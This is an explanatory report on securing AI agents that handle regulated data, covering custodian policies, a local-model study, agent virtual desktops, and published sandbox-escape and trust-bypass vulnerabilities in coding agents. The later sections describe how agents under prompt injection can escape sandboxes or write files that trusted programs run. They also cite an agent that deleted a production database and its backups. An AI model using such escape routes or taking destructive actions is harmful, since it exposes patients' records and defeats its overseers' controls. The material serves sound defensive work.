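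Data custodians can refuse arrangements that the law permits. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) gives approved researchers access to data from long-running population studies, linked to sources such as health records. The researchers work in a trusted research environment, a controlled system whose staff are meant to check results before releasing them.

UK LLC's policy, last updated in May 2026, bars researchers from bringing in any fully or partly trained AI model, its weights (the numbers that training produces) or related training materials. They can't take any model out either. Researchers may use AI methods inside the environment if the project has approval and the method doesn't risk disclosing personal data. For example, a researcher could train a small model there to predict illness, but would have to leave it behind. Adding AI to an approved project requires ethical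 approval if the method is novel or contentious and, ultimately, a new application.

UK LLC attributes its caution to concerns among participants and the public about data security, disclosure and unfair or biased results. It doesn't give separate technical reasons for banning model exports and imports. One good reason to ban exports is that a model can memorise parts of its training data, and a person checking outputs can inspect a table of averages far more easily than millions of weights. The import ban is harder to explain this way, since an imported model that never leaves can't carry records out in its weights. The import ban also rules out any agent based on an existing language model, even one that needs no internet connection. UK LLC expects to review the policy and probably to allow more models in as it understands the risks better.

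The courts service of England and Wales (HMCTS) takes a more permissive approach to coding agents. Its *Agentic Coding* requires developers to run agents in a development container, which holds their editor and tools, to isolate the agents from other workspaces. Developers must not mount the host's main system folders, home folders or login keys. They must remove all special system privileges from the container and restore only those the work requires. They must not use Docker's "privileged" setting, because it gives the container full access to the host.

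HMCTS's network rules are weaker. Developers "should" block non-essential internet addresses, whereas NVIDIA's testers treat network restrictions as mandatory. The guidance also refers to a list of blocked domains. If a team reads this literally and blocks only the listed addresses, the agent can send data to any other address. An allowlist is safer because it blocks unknown addresses by default. HMCTS also tells developers to keep passwords and keys out of prompts, on the assumption that prompts and tool logs may be retained.

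The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in December 2025, tells developers across government never to handle sensitive production data or secrets in development environments, because a coding assistant may send its provider anything that is open or present in the workspace. It also warns that using an assistant may create unacceptable risks if a team develops and runs a live service from the same environment.

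Much of this guidance concerns assistants that suggest code for a programmer to accept. The warning about workspaces applies even more to agents, which open files on their own. But the guidance argues against a ban, partly because staff might turn to unapproved tools. It recommends business contracts over free accounts, whose providers often train models on prompts. It also suggests running open-source models locally.

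### Can local models replace a provider?

Using a local model would avoid sending records to a model provider, and many custodians leave researchers little alternative. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, July 2026) notes that even some licences that let researchers keep data on their own computers forbid them to send individual records to an outside cloud service. The study, led from University College London, tested whether agents based on freely downloadable models could do useful work under such restrictions.

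The researchers used Next Steps, a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Preparing its data involves tedious work such as combining answers from different years, grouping job types and marking why an answer is missing. The team set 20 such tasks, which together produce 102 variables. For each task, the agent received the raw files, descriptions of their contents and detailed instructions. It then wrote and ran code in the statistical language R, correcting its own errors.

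Each of eight models attempted every task three times. The researchers compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced staff had prepared. A categorical variable passed if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a numerical variable had to match almost exactly.

| Model | Estimated hardware | Variables produced correctly | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | High-end | 85.9% | 75.0% |
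| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | High-end | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainstream | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | High-end | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | High-end | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mainstream | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mainstream | 52.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Lightweight | None | None |

High-end hardware here means one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, or a Mac with at least 32 GB. A mainstream graphics card with 8 to 16 GB, or a standard laptop, should run the middle group of models. A hospital or university could easily afford either. These hardware requirements are estimates for compressed versions of the models. Compression can reduce accuracy, so a buyer should test the version it intends to use. The smallest model failed because it couldn't reliably format its requests for tools.

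The agents did well on variables with familiar definitions, such as sex and body mass index. No model ever fully completed the housing tenure task, which depended on categories specific to the survey. Detailed instructions helped a great deal. Given only a brief description of each variable, the best model got about 63% of the variables it produced right. Someone therefore has to work out some of the details in advance, which reduces the time saved.

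Mistakes can be hard to notice. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced valid results, coded some missing incomes as "1" instead of "-1". Its script ran without a warning and the data looked plausible, but the error reversed the estimated relationship between working at 19 and income at 32. The best model's data gave the same results as the human-prepared data in all six statistical comparisons.

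Local models are practical, on these results, for drafting data preparation code that a researcher then checks, which is how Nixon and colleagues expect people to use them. The results don't support leaving the work to an unsupervised agent, since even the best model left a quarter of its attempts incomplete. The study covers one survey, and some models may have seen the public code behind the human-prepared dataset in training. It didn't test a hosted model on the same tasks, so it can't show how much accuracy a custodian gives up by refusing to use a provider. It also didn't test whether an agent would leak records through some other channel.

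Nixon and colleagues, including Andy Boyd of UK LLC, suggest installing such models inside trusted research environments. UK LLC's policy currently forbids this.

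## Virtual desktops for agents: what the product documentation shows

Nixon and colleagues propose putting the model in the same environment as the records. With the virtual desktops that Microsoft and Amazon now sell for agents, the model usually runs outside the desktop and operates it remotely. Amazon suggests using its version for insurance claims and patient record updates, so it matters where the contents of the screen are sent.

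### Inside the desktop or outside it

An agent can run inside a virtual desktop like any other program. It opens files and reads the screen on the remote machine, and the records stay there unless the agent sends them elsewhere. A hosted model still receives the prompts, but over a connection that the administrator can restrict with an allowlist. Microsoft reports that some language models can also run directly on Cloud PCs, the virtual desktops it rents out, and presents this as a way for developers to avoid usage charges.

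An agent can also run outside the desktop and control it remotely. The agent requests a screenshot, passes it to the model, and sends back a click or keystrokes. Microsoft's *Architecture overview* describes this design for Windows 365 for Agents, with the model and the agent program in a separate "agentic app". *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calls the same approach "bring-your-own-agent". The customer supplies the agent and the model, and AWS supplies the desktop. The agent can run in any cloud or on the customer's premises, according to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)* (2026).

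Remote control has some security advantages. The agent's own keys can stay off the desktop, and the desktop service can wipe the machine between tasks without affecting the agent.

When an agent controls a virtual desktop remotely, however, regulated data shown on the screen leaves the desktop in screenshots. A clerk who views a patient list also receives a picture of it, but an agent can store the picture, forward it or convert it back into text. The agent's computer therefore does more than exchange the keyboard, video and mouse signals that the US defence rules exempt. The desktop's allowlist probably can't block the screenshots, because they travel over the service's own control connection, which has to stay open for the agent to work.

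AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) promises agents "the same identity controls, network isolation, and compliance boundaries as human users". Those controls determine who can open the desktop and what it can reach, but not what the agent's operator does with screenshots of it. A customer may even buy such a desktop to move data out of it. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, gives the example of a reporting application that uses Windows 365 for Agents to copy data from the windows of a custom program.

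### A Windows 365 for Agents session

Microsoft released Windows 365 for Agents for general use in the week of June 1, 2026, according to its *What's new* (2026). Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* divides a session into five phases: prepare, acquire, connect, act and release.

The hospital's administrators first create a pool of Cloud PCs. They choose the region, size and image (the template of installed software) and decide which agents may use the pool. The Cloud PCs run in Microsoft's cloud account, not the hospital's. Each contains a small program that carries out the agent's commands.

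The agent's application then acquires a machine from the pool, which can take up to 30 seconds. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* explains that the application receives a session identifier, an address for tool calls and another for live screen sharing.

The application also determines whose identity the session uses. Microsoft says agents have their own accounts, separate from human users' accounts, so that administrators can trace each action to the agent that took it. But the API's default is an ordinary session tied to a human user's identity. An agent session needs an extra token, and the customer has to contact Microsoft to set it up. The application can also request a session under a system account with no user attached. If the hospital wants its logs to distinguish the agent from the clerk, it should check which kind of session its supplier requests.

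Next, the agent connects to the Cloud PC through an authenticated channel and receives a list of tools. A staff member can watch the session through a separate channel and take over the mouse and keyboard.

The agent then looks at the screen, chooses an action, carries it out and looks again. It can also collect data without taking screenshots. The *Windows 365 for Agents MCP server reference*, which is available in an unofficial copy of Microsoft's tool list, describes tools that return all the text recognised on the screen, up to 512 KB of text from a web page, or the contents of the clipboard. The agent can also run commands and Python code on the Cloud PC and receive the output.

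Some of these tools have built-in limits. The tool for reading browser cookies hides their values, which someone could use to take over a logged-in session. Commands must match an allowlist, and Python code can use at most 512 MB of memory and run for at most 30 seconds. These limits protect the machine and some of its credentials, but they don't separate patient data such as diagnoses from harmless text. The command allowlist restricts which programs the agent can start but not which network addresses they can contact, so the hospital needs separate egress rules.

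Microsoft adds that its Purview data loss prevention rules extend to agents. Its security overview doesn't specify whether those rules inspect the screenshots agents receive. A hospital that plans to rely on Purview should ask Microsoft whether they do, and test it.

A session has no maximum length. It stays open as long as the agent sends at least one request every 30 minutes, and Microsoft suggests requesting the screen size to keep a waiting session open. Because Microsoft clears the Cloud PC only when the session ends, a week-long session can accumulate a week of downloaded records and temporary files. The hospital can avoid this by having the application release the Cloud PC after each batch of claims.

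When the application releases the Cloud PC, Microsoft closes the channels, destroys the session's credentials and returns the machine to its original state. Before this cleanup finishes, Microsoft confirms to the application that it has accepted the release request. If the application never releases the machine, Microsoft reclaims it after 30 minutes without activity.

The reset covers only the Cloud PC. Microsoft advises developers to save progress regularly to external storage, because an interrupted session loses any unsaved work. If the billing agent saves half-finished claims, patient data will remain in that storage after the reset. Saving only the reference numbers of completed claims would let the agent resume while storing much less patient data there.

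### An Amazon WorkSpaces session

Amazon's service runs on WorkSpaces Applications, which streams Windows programs from AWS's servers. An administrator creates a "stack", a set of access and storage settings, and links it to a "fleet" of machines.

The agent must prove its identity by signing each request with AWS credentials. The sample permissions in AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* allow every agent action on every resource, which is convenient for a 15-minute tutorial but far too broad for an agent that handles patient records. AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* shows how to restrict the permissions to a particular stack.

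The application then generates a streaming address (a temporary web address for a desktop session) and includes it with every request. By default, an address created in AWS's console is valid for 30 minutes. If the machines belong to the hospital's Windows domain (its central system of staff accounts), the agent instead presents a signed statement from the hospital's login service. The hospital can then give the agent a domain account and apply the same access policies it uses for staff.

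Once connected, the agent can click, scroll, press keys, type up to 10,000 characters at a time and take screenshots. AWS's server carries out each action on the desktop and returns the result to the agent. According to the set-up guide, administrators must enable screenshots for any agent that can use the mouse and keyboard.

Administrators can also forward their own tools from the desktop to the agent. AWS promotes this feature for its accuracy, speed and lower cost, but it could also greatly reduce how much data leaves the desktop. A tool that looks up one claim and returns the refusal code sends the agent a few characters, whereas a screenshot might show data on 25 patients. AWS defines a separate permission for taking screenshots, so an administrator should be able to withhold it from an agent that uses only forwarded tools.

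A badly chosen tool can have the opposite effect. For example, AWS's sample configuration includes a file tool pointed at a user's Documents folder, and such a tool could return whole files. Forwarded tools run with the desktop user's permissions, so the hospital has to restrict both the account and the tool's code.

According to AWS's technical documentation, its CloudTrail service records an agent's tool calls only if the customer configures it to log "data events", and screenshot storage is optional. The product page, *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, says that CloudTrail logs every tool call and that Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, holds the screenshots. A hospital that relied on the product page could discover after an incident that it had no record of what the agent clicked.

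Staff can also watch a session live, and in one mode they can stop the agent. When the agent disconnects, the desktop keeps running by default until a timeout expires, possibly with patient records still open. Developers can change a setting so that the session ends when the agent closes its connection.

AWS's *Overview* notes that agents can also connect to an image builder, the machine on which administrators prepare the template for later desktops. If a prompt injection led an agent to alter the template, new desktops would inherit the change, so replacing a desktop would not remove it. The hospital should keep untrusted files off the image builder and have someone review each image before use.

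### Amazon's preview limits

AWS opened a preview of the service on May 5, 2026 and released it for general use on June 30. AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, which dates from the preview, says the service supported only Windows Server images and did not support domain-joined machines, machines that host several sessions at once, or VPC endpoints. A VPC endpoint connects a customer's section of Amazon's network to an AWS service without sending traffic over the public internet.

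The June release added support for domain-joined machines, but its announcement doesn't mention VPC endpoints for the agent's connection. The current set-up guide allows a VPC endpoint for Amazon S3, but that endpoint connects the desktops to stored files, not the agent to the desktop. A hospital whose agents have no internet access should confirm with AWS that a private connection between agent and desktop is available before designing a system around one.

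The agent would receive the same screenshots even over a private connection. Those screenshots go wherever the agent runs. AWS offers the service in 13 regions, including London and Frankfurt, but if an agent in Virginia uses a London desktop, the screenshots go to Virginia.

### How many records leave through screenshots

Suppose a billing program shows 25 patients per screen and an agent takes 200 screenshots while looking for denied claims. The agent could send 5,000 patient rows (25 × 200) to wherever it runs without anyone copying a file or using the clipboard. A log of its actions would show mostly scrolling and clicking.

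The figure of 5,000 patients is an upper limit, because agents often take another screenshot to check the result of a click. If this agent captured each screen four times, the 200 screenshots would show 50 different screens, or 1,250 patients. Resending old screenshots with each prompt creates more copies but doesn't expose more patients.

Text tools can move records much faster than screenshots. Microsoft's tool list limits web page text to 512 KB per call, which is about 2,600 rows at 200 characters each, if the page has that many. An agent would need about 105 screenshots to collect the same number.

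Restricting the agent's account works here as it did for the insurer's database. If the account can open only today's 40 refused claims, the agent can expose at most 40 patients' data, no matter how many screenshots it takes. The hospital can also hide columns the task doesn't need, such as home addresses. Limiting screenshots would be a poor substitute, since the agent could reach the limit before it finished and could still have seen the wrong patients' records.

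### Clipboard, drive and other redirection

Redirection links parts of the user's computer to the remote desktop. With clipboard redirection, a clerk can copy a patient's details on the virtual desktop and paste them into a document on a laptop. Text copied on the laptop also becomes available on the virtual desktop. An agent running there may be able to read a password the clerk has just copied for another purpose, or find hidden instructions in text copied from a web page.

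Drive redirection makes the laptop's disk appear as a folder on the virtual desktop. Saving a file to that folder takes data off the virtual desktop, and opening a file from it can bring in malware. A redirected USB stick carries the same risks. Printer redirection mainly sends data out, because the clerk can print a remote record at home.

Some organisations need to let users paste into a virtual desktop but not copy out of it. AnkurV, who worked with protected health information, asked on a Microsoft forum for a way to do this in Azure Virtual Desktop. At the time, the service's clipboard seemed to work either in both directions or not at all. Microsoft has since added controls over the direction of copying and the types of data allowed.

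Microsoft also announced in 2025 that it would turn off clipboard, drive, USB and printer redirection by default on newly created and rebuilt Cloud PCs, with a gradual rollout from the second half of the year (Su, 2025, *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs*). Ordinary USB keyboards, mice and webcams would still work. Two months earlier, it had announced the same default for new groups of machines in Azure Virtual Desktop (Su, 2025, *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop*).

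Existing machines kept their old settings. Some shared Cloud PCs keep them even after a rebuild if the administrator starts it from the individual device's page, because the old provisioning policy still applies. The administrator has to rebuild these machines from the policy page instead.

An existing policy can also reverse the new default. Suppose a hospital wrote a policy in 2023 that turned on the clipboard for all billing staff. When it adds a new Cloud PC to the billing group, the machine starts with the clipboard off, but Intune, Microsoft's device management service, applies the old policy and turns the clipboard on. The hospital should review its old policies before relying on the new default.

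Microsoft's guidance on conflicting settings varies by product. For Azure Virtual Desktop, Su writes that settings in the Azure portal take precedence over Intune and Group Policy, Microsoft's older system for managing Windows settings. Microsoft's *Context-based Redirections (Preview)*, which covers some editions of Windows 365, says that the most restrictive policy applies. An organisation that uses both products can't assume that the same combination of settings will have the same effect in each.

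Microsoft's *Configure clipboard redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol* recommends that Azure Virtual Desktop customers allow the clipboard on each machine and control it through the settings for the whole group of machines. This is easier to manage, but one mistaken change to the group settings could enable the clipboard on every machine. Blocking it in both places would be safer for desktops that never need a clipboard.

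A machine may also fail to behave as its policy specifies. In comments under Su's June announcement, a customer reported that copying and pasting had stopped working reliably in mid-August and that the recommended override didn't restore it. That fault blocked data rather than releasing it.

Other suppliers use different defaults. Citrix, a large supplier of virtual desktop software, still allows clipboard redirection unless an administrator turns it off.

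None of these documents gives a measured rate of clipboard leaks from remote desktops or reports a leak caused by an agent. The argument for turning off clipboard redirection therefore rests on reasoning about the design. That reasoning is fairly strong for human users, who can paste a record into a laptop in a few seconds.

Turning off redirection does much less to restrict an agent that operates the desktop from outside. The clipboard tool in Windows 365 for Agents reads the Cloud PC's clipboard and returns the contents through the tool connection. Redirection settings control the separate connection to a user's own computer, so they probably don't affect the tool. Su's announcement came out before the agent product and doesn't mention it. To stop the agent from reading the clipboard, the hospital would need to block the tool itself, but screenshots would still show anything on the screen.

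Redirection matters more when a person and an agent share a desktop. If the agent copies a patient's details while filling in a form, a shared clipboard makes them available on the person's laptop.

### Copies that outlast the session

If the hospital turns on screenshot storage in Amazon WorkSpaces, AWS saves the images, sorted by date and session, in an S3 bucket, a storage area that the hospital controls. In the billing example, the bucket would hold a second copy of up to 5,000 patient rows, in addition to the one the agent received. The images help investigators see what was on the screen when the agent acted, but anyone who can open the bucket can read the records without an account on the billing system.

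According to the preview documentation, the service uploads screenshots with the agent's own credentials, which must have permission to write to the bucket. An attacker who obtained those credentials might therefore be able to replace the screenshots that show what happened. The hospital can guard against this by keeping earlier versions of each screenshot and preventing the agent's account from deleting them.

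Two other storage options create further copies in S3. Home folders keep the files that the agent saves, and settings persistence carries application and Windows settings from one session to the next. The saved settings can contain patients' names, for example in a list of recently opened files.

Microsoft offers developers a live view and, on request, time-stamped audit screenshots. The live view streams the Cloud PC's screen to a web page in the agent supplier's application, so anyone watching can see the records and could record the screen.

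| Copy | Who controls it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files on a Microsoft Cloud PC | Microsoft and the customer | The reset at the end of the session |
| Screenshots and text sent to the agent | Whoever runs the agent and the model | Their own deletion rules |
| Saved progress | Whoever runs the external storage | Their own deletion rules |
| Stored screenshots in Amazon WorkSpaces | The customer | The customer's deletion rules |
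| Home folders and saved settings in Amazon WorkSpaces | The customer | The customer's deletion rules |
| Recordings of a live view | Whoever made them | Deletion by that person or organisation |

Resetting the desktop therefore removes only one of these copies. The hospital has to decide who can open the others and how long to keep them. It can also create fewer copies. For routine audits, a log of which claims the agent opened and changed may be enough, and the hospital could store screenshots only for tests and a small sample of live sessions.

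### Testing the settings

None of this documentation shows how many customers have left clipboard sharing enabled, how many store screenshots without realising it, or whether a blocked channel stays blocked after an update. Microsoft and AWS also have a commercial reason to present their controls favourably, as suggested by the difference between how AWS describes logging on its product page and in its technical instructions.

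A hospital can answer some of these questions for its own system by testing it with an invented patient record that contains a unique phrase. Staff should try to copy the record out through each redirection channel, from both a managed and a personal laptop, then let the agent process the record, end the session, and search for the phrase in the agent's logs, the storage buckets and any saved progress. They should check screenshots separately, because an ordinary text search won't find a phrase inside an image.

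## Vulnerability reports: mounted folders and shared files

A mounted folder gives a container or virtual machine access to files on another machine, as a redirected drive does for a virtual desktop. The vendors' documents on redirection contain no reports of leaks caused by agents. The evidence on shared folders is better because researchers and vendors have published several faults in widely used agents, along with the fixes.

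### Why agents need host files

A new container has no insurance claims in it, so before an agent can analyse any, the insurer has to connect the container to a database or give it files from the host. Files are often the safer choice because staff can pick exactly which ones to share. Anthropic mounts folders in Claude Cowork because Claude needs some of the user's files to be useful.

Each mount is therefore a deliberate opening in the boundary. An agent that reads a mounted file is using the environment as intended, whatever it then does with the contents. Anthropic warns Cowork users that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. This applies to cloud sessions too, because they can open files in connected folders through the desktop app while it is online.

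### What each mount mode protects

Cowork's three mount modes differ in whether they protect a folder's secrecy, integrity or availability. Secrecy means that only authorised people learn the contents, integrity means that nobody changes them wrongly, and availability means that they are there when someone needs them.

| Mode | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Yes | Yes |
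| Read-write without delete | No | No | Partly |
| Read-write | No | No | No |

A read-only mount protects the original files from damage. If a billing agent misunderstands a request and tries to change or delete claims in a mounted folder, the attempt fails. The mount doesn't keep the claims secret, because the agent can still read and disclose them. But it does prevent the agent from copying patients' details from elsewhere into a mounted folder that another department can open.

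Some work, such as correcting claim files in place, needs a read-write mount. Withholding permission to delete prevents accidental file deletion, but an agent that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it, so a claim can be lost even though its file remains. An insurer that uses either writable mode therefore needs backups that the agent can't reach. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database also deleted the backups.

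Administrators should also check which programs a read-only setting applies to. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, marking a folder "Read only" in the organisation's settings stops Claude's file tools from changing it, but in the app's coding tab, commands and connected tool servers still can. The app also ignores the setting on a home folder. A read-only mount enforced by the operating system is safer because it applies to every ordinary program in the container. Administrators can test the restriction by asking the agent to create a file in the folder twice, once with its file tool and once by running a command.

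### Mounts wider than the task

The simplest fault is a mount that covers more than the task needs. A clerk who wants help with one spreadsheet may connect the whole Documents folder because the spreadsheet is in it. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns about a user who accidentally connects a folder of student records. It also warns that there would be no audit trail, but this is out of date because Anthropic now offers administrators records of Cowork activity.

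Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder Claude can access. A claims analyst can't fully follow that advice, because the job requires working with personal data. In practice, the analyst can make a new folder for each task and copy in only the records needed for it.

Users can also share less by attaching individual files instead of a folder. In the edition of Claude Desktop that Anthropic sells to government agencies, connecting a folder to a Cowork session mounts all of it, and Claude's changes go straight to the disk. When a user attaches single files, the app puts copies or links in a separate folder and mounts that folder read-only, so only the attached files are exposed.

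Administrators can restrict the choice in advance with a list of permitted folders. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, in its July 2026 version, sets out three possibilities for the edition that runs on third-party platforms:

- With no list, users can connect any folder they can open themselves. Standard Claude Desktop has the same default.
- With a list, they can connect only folders inside the listed ones.
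- With an empty list, they can't connect any, and the agent has only its own temporary storage.

By November, Anthropic had added read-only entries to the list of folders. Claude can read every listed folder, whether or not it is read-only, so Anthropic tells administrators to list work folders and never the home folder, which holds login keys and start-up files.

The list confines coding sessions much less than Cowork sessions. On Macs and Linux computers, commands in a coding session can read any file the user's account can open, unless an administrator turns on a setting that blocks this. On Windows, these commands run without an operating-system sandbox. An insurer whose claims staff use Windows laptops should probably turn coding sessions off for them, which Anthropic's device policies allow.

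### The Claude Cowork shared-files report

In July 2026 the firm Accomplish AI reported that Cowork's virtual machine mounted far more than the folder the user chose. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), local sessions on Macs shared the whole disk with the virtual machine, so an agent that used a kernel flaw to gain administrator rights in the virtual machine could read and change the user's files anywhere on the Mac.

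Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder were visible inside the virtual machine. That was accurate for ordinary programs, but an administrator inside the machine could see the rest of the disk. A design review has to assume that a program may gain administrator rights, so a customer should ask a vendor what the host shares with the virtual machine, as well as what the agent can normally see.

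Accomplish AI mainly recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected or, failing that, sharing the disk read-only. For regulated data, the two fixes differ in how much the agent can read. Suppose an analyst's Mac has 200 masked claims in a connected folder and an unmasked export of 60,000 claims in Downloads. If Cowork shared only the connected folder, an agent with administrator rights in the guest could reach the 200 masked claims. If it shared the whole disk read-only, the agent couldn't alter anything but could still read all 60,000.

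The firm also recommends turning off kernel features that ordinary sessions don't need, which would make it harder to gain administrator rights. Oren Yomtov, the firm's principal security researcher, argues that patching individual kernel flaws isn't enough because similar ones appear regularly. This is a good reason to narrow the share first, since a narrower share limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

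Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies generally give to reports they consider useful but not in need of a fix. The Hacker News did not report the reasons for the decision. Newer versions of Cowork avoid the fault by running sessions in the cloud by default, but The Hacker News reported that people who ran it locally were still exposed.

On individual plans, only tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally. Organisations that use local sessions should ask Anthropic whether the virtual machine still shares the whole disk.

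### Links that lead out of an approved folder

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. Someone might put a link called "last year" in an approved claims folder so that colleagues can find the archive. A program that checks only the path name will treat the link as inside the approved folder, but when the program opens it, the operating system follows the link to the archive outside.

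The remedy is to follow the link first and then check whether the final location is inside the approved folder. Anthropic says developers could get this order wrong but doesn't report an incident in which Cowork did. According to its current documentation, Claude Desktop checks the final location, including for paths that go up to a parent folder.

Link checking matters most when a program outside the boundary opens files for the agent. Inside a container, a link normally points within the container's own file system, so a link to an archive on the host fails unless somebody has mounted that archive too. In local Cowork sessions, however, the agent program reads connected folders from outside the virtual machine, where the archive does exist.

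Staff can avoid the problem by copying records into the task folder instead of linking to them. A linked file may also gain new records after someone has approved it, while a copy stays the same.

### Settings read before the user agrees

Software projects often contain settings for the tools that work on them. These can include hooks, which are commands a tool runs automatically at a certain point, such as when it starts. A hook might check the format of each file, but an attacker could write one that runs harmful code. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there.

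Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup and ran a hook from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's agreement before reading or running any of the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat a newly opened project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

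GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a flaw that let project code run before the user accepted the confirmation prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in an update that most users received automatically.

A similar fault appeared after the period Anthropic's account covers. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), a public advisory from March, explains that Claude Code read its permission mode, which determines which actions need approval, from the project's settings before deciding whether to ask the user to trust the project. A hostile project could therefore set a permissive mode without the trust question appearing. Anthropic released a fix by automatic update, according to OSV (2026).

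In April another advisory, OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), described a fault in how Claude Code decided whether the user already trusted a folder. Claude Code relied on a pointer stored inside the project and didn't check where the pointer led, so a hostile project could pass as one the user had approved earlier. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder, and the user had to download the hostile project and run Claude Code in it. Rapid7 lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed.

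OSV lists both 2026 faults with a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. The score reflects how hard a fault is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone has exploited it.

The recurrence suggests that developers can't rely on fixing each premature read of a settings file as reports come in. A sturdier design would send all requests for project settings through one piece of code that blocks them until the user agrees. Before each release, the developer could open a hostile sample project and confirm that nothing ran or changed before the consent prompt appeared.

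An insurer's staff can stop a supplier's project from changing the agent's settings by building them into the container and configuring the agent to ignore settings in mounted folders. If a product can't ignore those settings, staff should remove settings files from anything they receive before mounting it.

### Files that trusted programs act on later

An agent can also cause harm outside its environment without opening any files there. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven faults in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

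The weakness comes from an old assumption that a person wrote a project's files and somebody reviewed them. A code editor may automatically run a task it finds in a project folder. If an agent wrote that task after reading a hostile document, the editor runs it with the user's full permissions. Confining the agent's writing to the project folder doesn't prevent this, because the editor loads tasks from that folder.

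Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers treat settings that can start programs as sensitive, and ask for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes them. They also recommend that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent, and that the product record which files the agent wrote so that other programs can treat them differently from files a person wrote.

Cohen and colleagues also found problems with services outside the sandbox and with lists of supposedly safe commands. In one case, an agent could reach Docker's control service, which manages containers and has broad access to the host. The remedy is to block such services unless the task needs them. In another case, Codex approved a command because its name looked harmless, although some of its options had side effects. Checking the whole command and what it will do is safer.

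Anthropic's documentation for government customers warns of a related problem with Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. A sandboxed command can alter scripts that Git runs when a developer saves changes. If the developer has exempted that step from the sandbox, the altered scripts run outside it. Keeping the step inside the sandbox or making the scripts read-only prevents this.

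A similar fault can occur in claims work when an agent writes its results to a spreadsheet that a program outside the container loads into the billing system every night. If the program accepts every correction in the file, the agent can change live claims without a password for the billing system. The program should accept only the expected columns and values, and hold corrections until a clerk approves them.

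### How vendors responded

| Product | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Programs outside the sandbox acted on project files that the agent could change (three findings) | Fixed |
| Codex | A command counted as safe because of its name | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a reward |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control service | Listed by Cohen and colleagues as fixed |
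| Antigravity | An incomplete list of blocked actions, and a project task that ran outside the sandbox | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Claude Cowork, local sessions on Macs | The whole disk shared with the virtual machine | Closed as informative, with no fix |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities and praised their quality. It lowered their severity ratings because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither vulnerability.

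Google's reasoning is fairly convincing for a programmer who opens only colleagues' projects, but much weaker for organisations that process documents from the public. An insurer's agent reads clinical notes and letters from strangers every day, so hidden instructions can reach it without anyone deciding to trust a suspicious project. In Anthropic's internal exercise, one email persuaded an employee to run a harmful prompt.

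Pillar Security, which published the seven findings, sells software that monitors how other programs use files written by agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But the patches from Cursor and OpenAI are good evidence that most of the faults were real.

A patch is not evidence of how often anyone exploited the fault. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were affected, but it was counting people who ran local Cowork sessions, whether or not they lost data. The lack of known victims isn't very reassuring, because security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. To estimate the rate of exploitation, investigators would need records from many computers showing which host files the virtual machine had opened.

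### A mount list for claims analysis

For the insurer's study of refused physiotherapy claims, a container that holds only the 200 masked claims could have the following storage.

| What the agent can use | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A folder with copies of the 200 masked claims | Read-only | The agent has to read the claims but has no need to change them |
| Billing codes and the insurer's refusal rules | Read-only | An accidental change could spoil later analyses too |
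| Analysis scripts and agent settings | Read-only | A later session or a program outside might run an altered script |
| An output folder, empty at the start | Read-write | The agent needs somewhere to put its report, and the folder has no existing files to damage |
| Temporary storage inside the container, not on the host | Read-write | Working copies disappear when staff delete the container |

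The insurer should not mount the home folder, the full claims archive, any login keys or the connection to Docker's control service. It should also create a separate output folder for each task. If the agent wrote to a shared departmental folder, it could read colleagues' files there, and they could open its report before anyone had checked it.

The agent can write to the host only in the output folder, so staff should treat that folder's contents as untrusted. For this task, the report needs only totals by billing code and a short explanation. A small program outside the container can reject files in any other format and search the text for member numbers that the masking missed. A clerk can read the explanation before passing it on.

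If 200 claims are too few, the insurer might replace them with all 60,000 from the past year. Only the first line of the list would change, and its mode would still be read-only, but the agent could then disclose 300 times as many claims.

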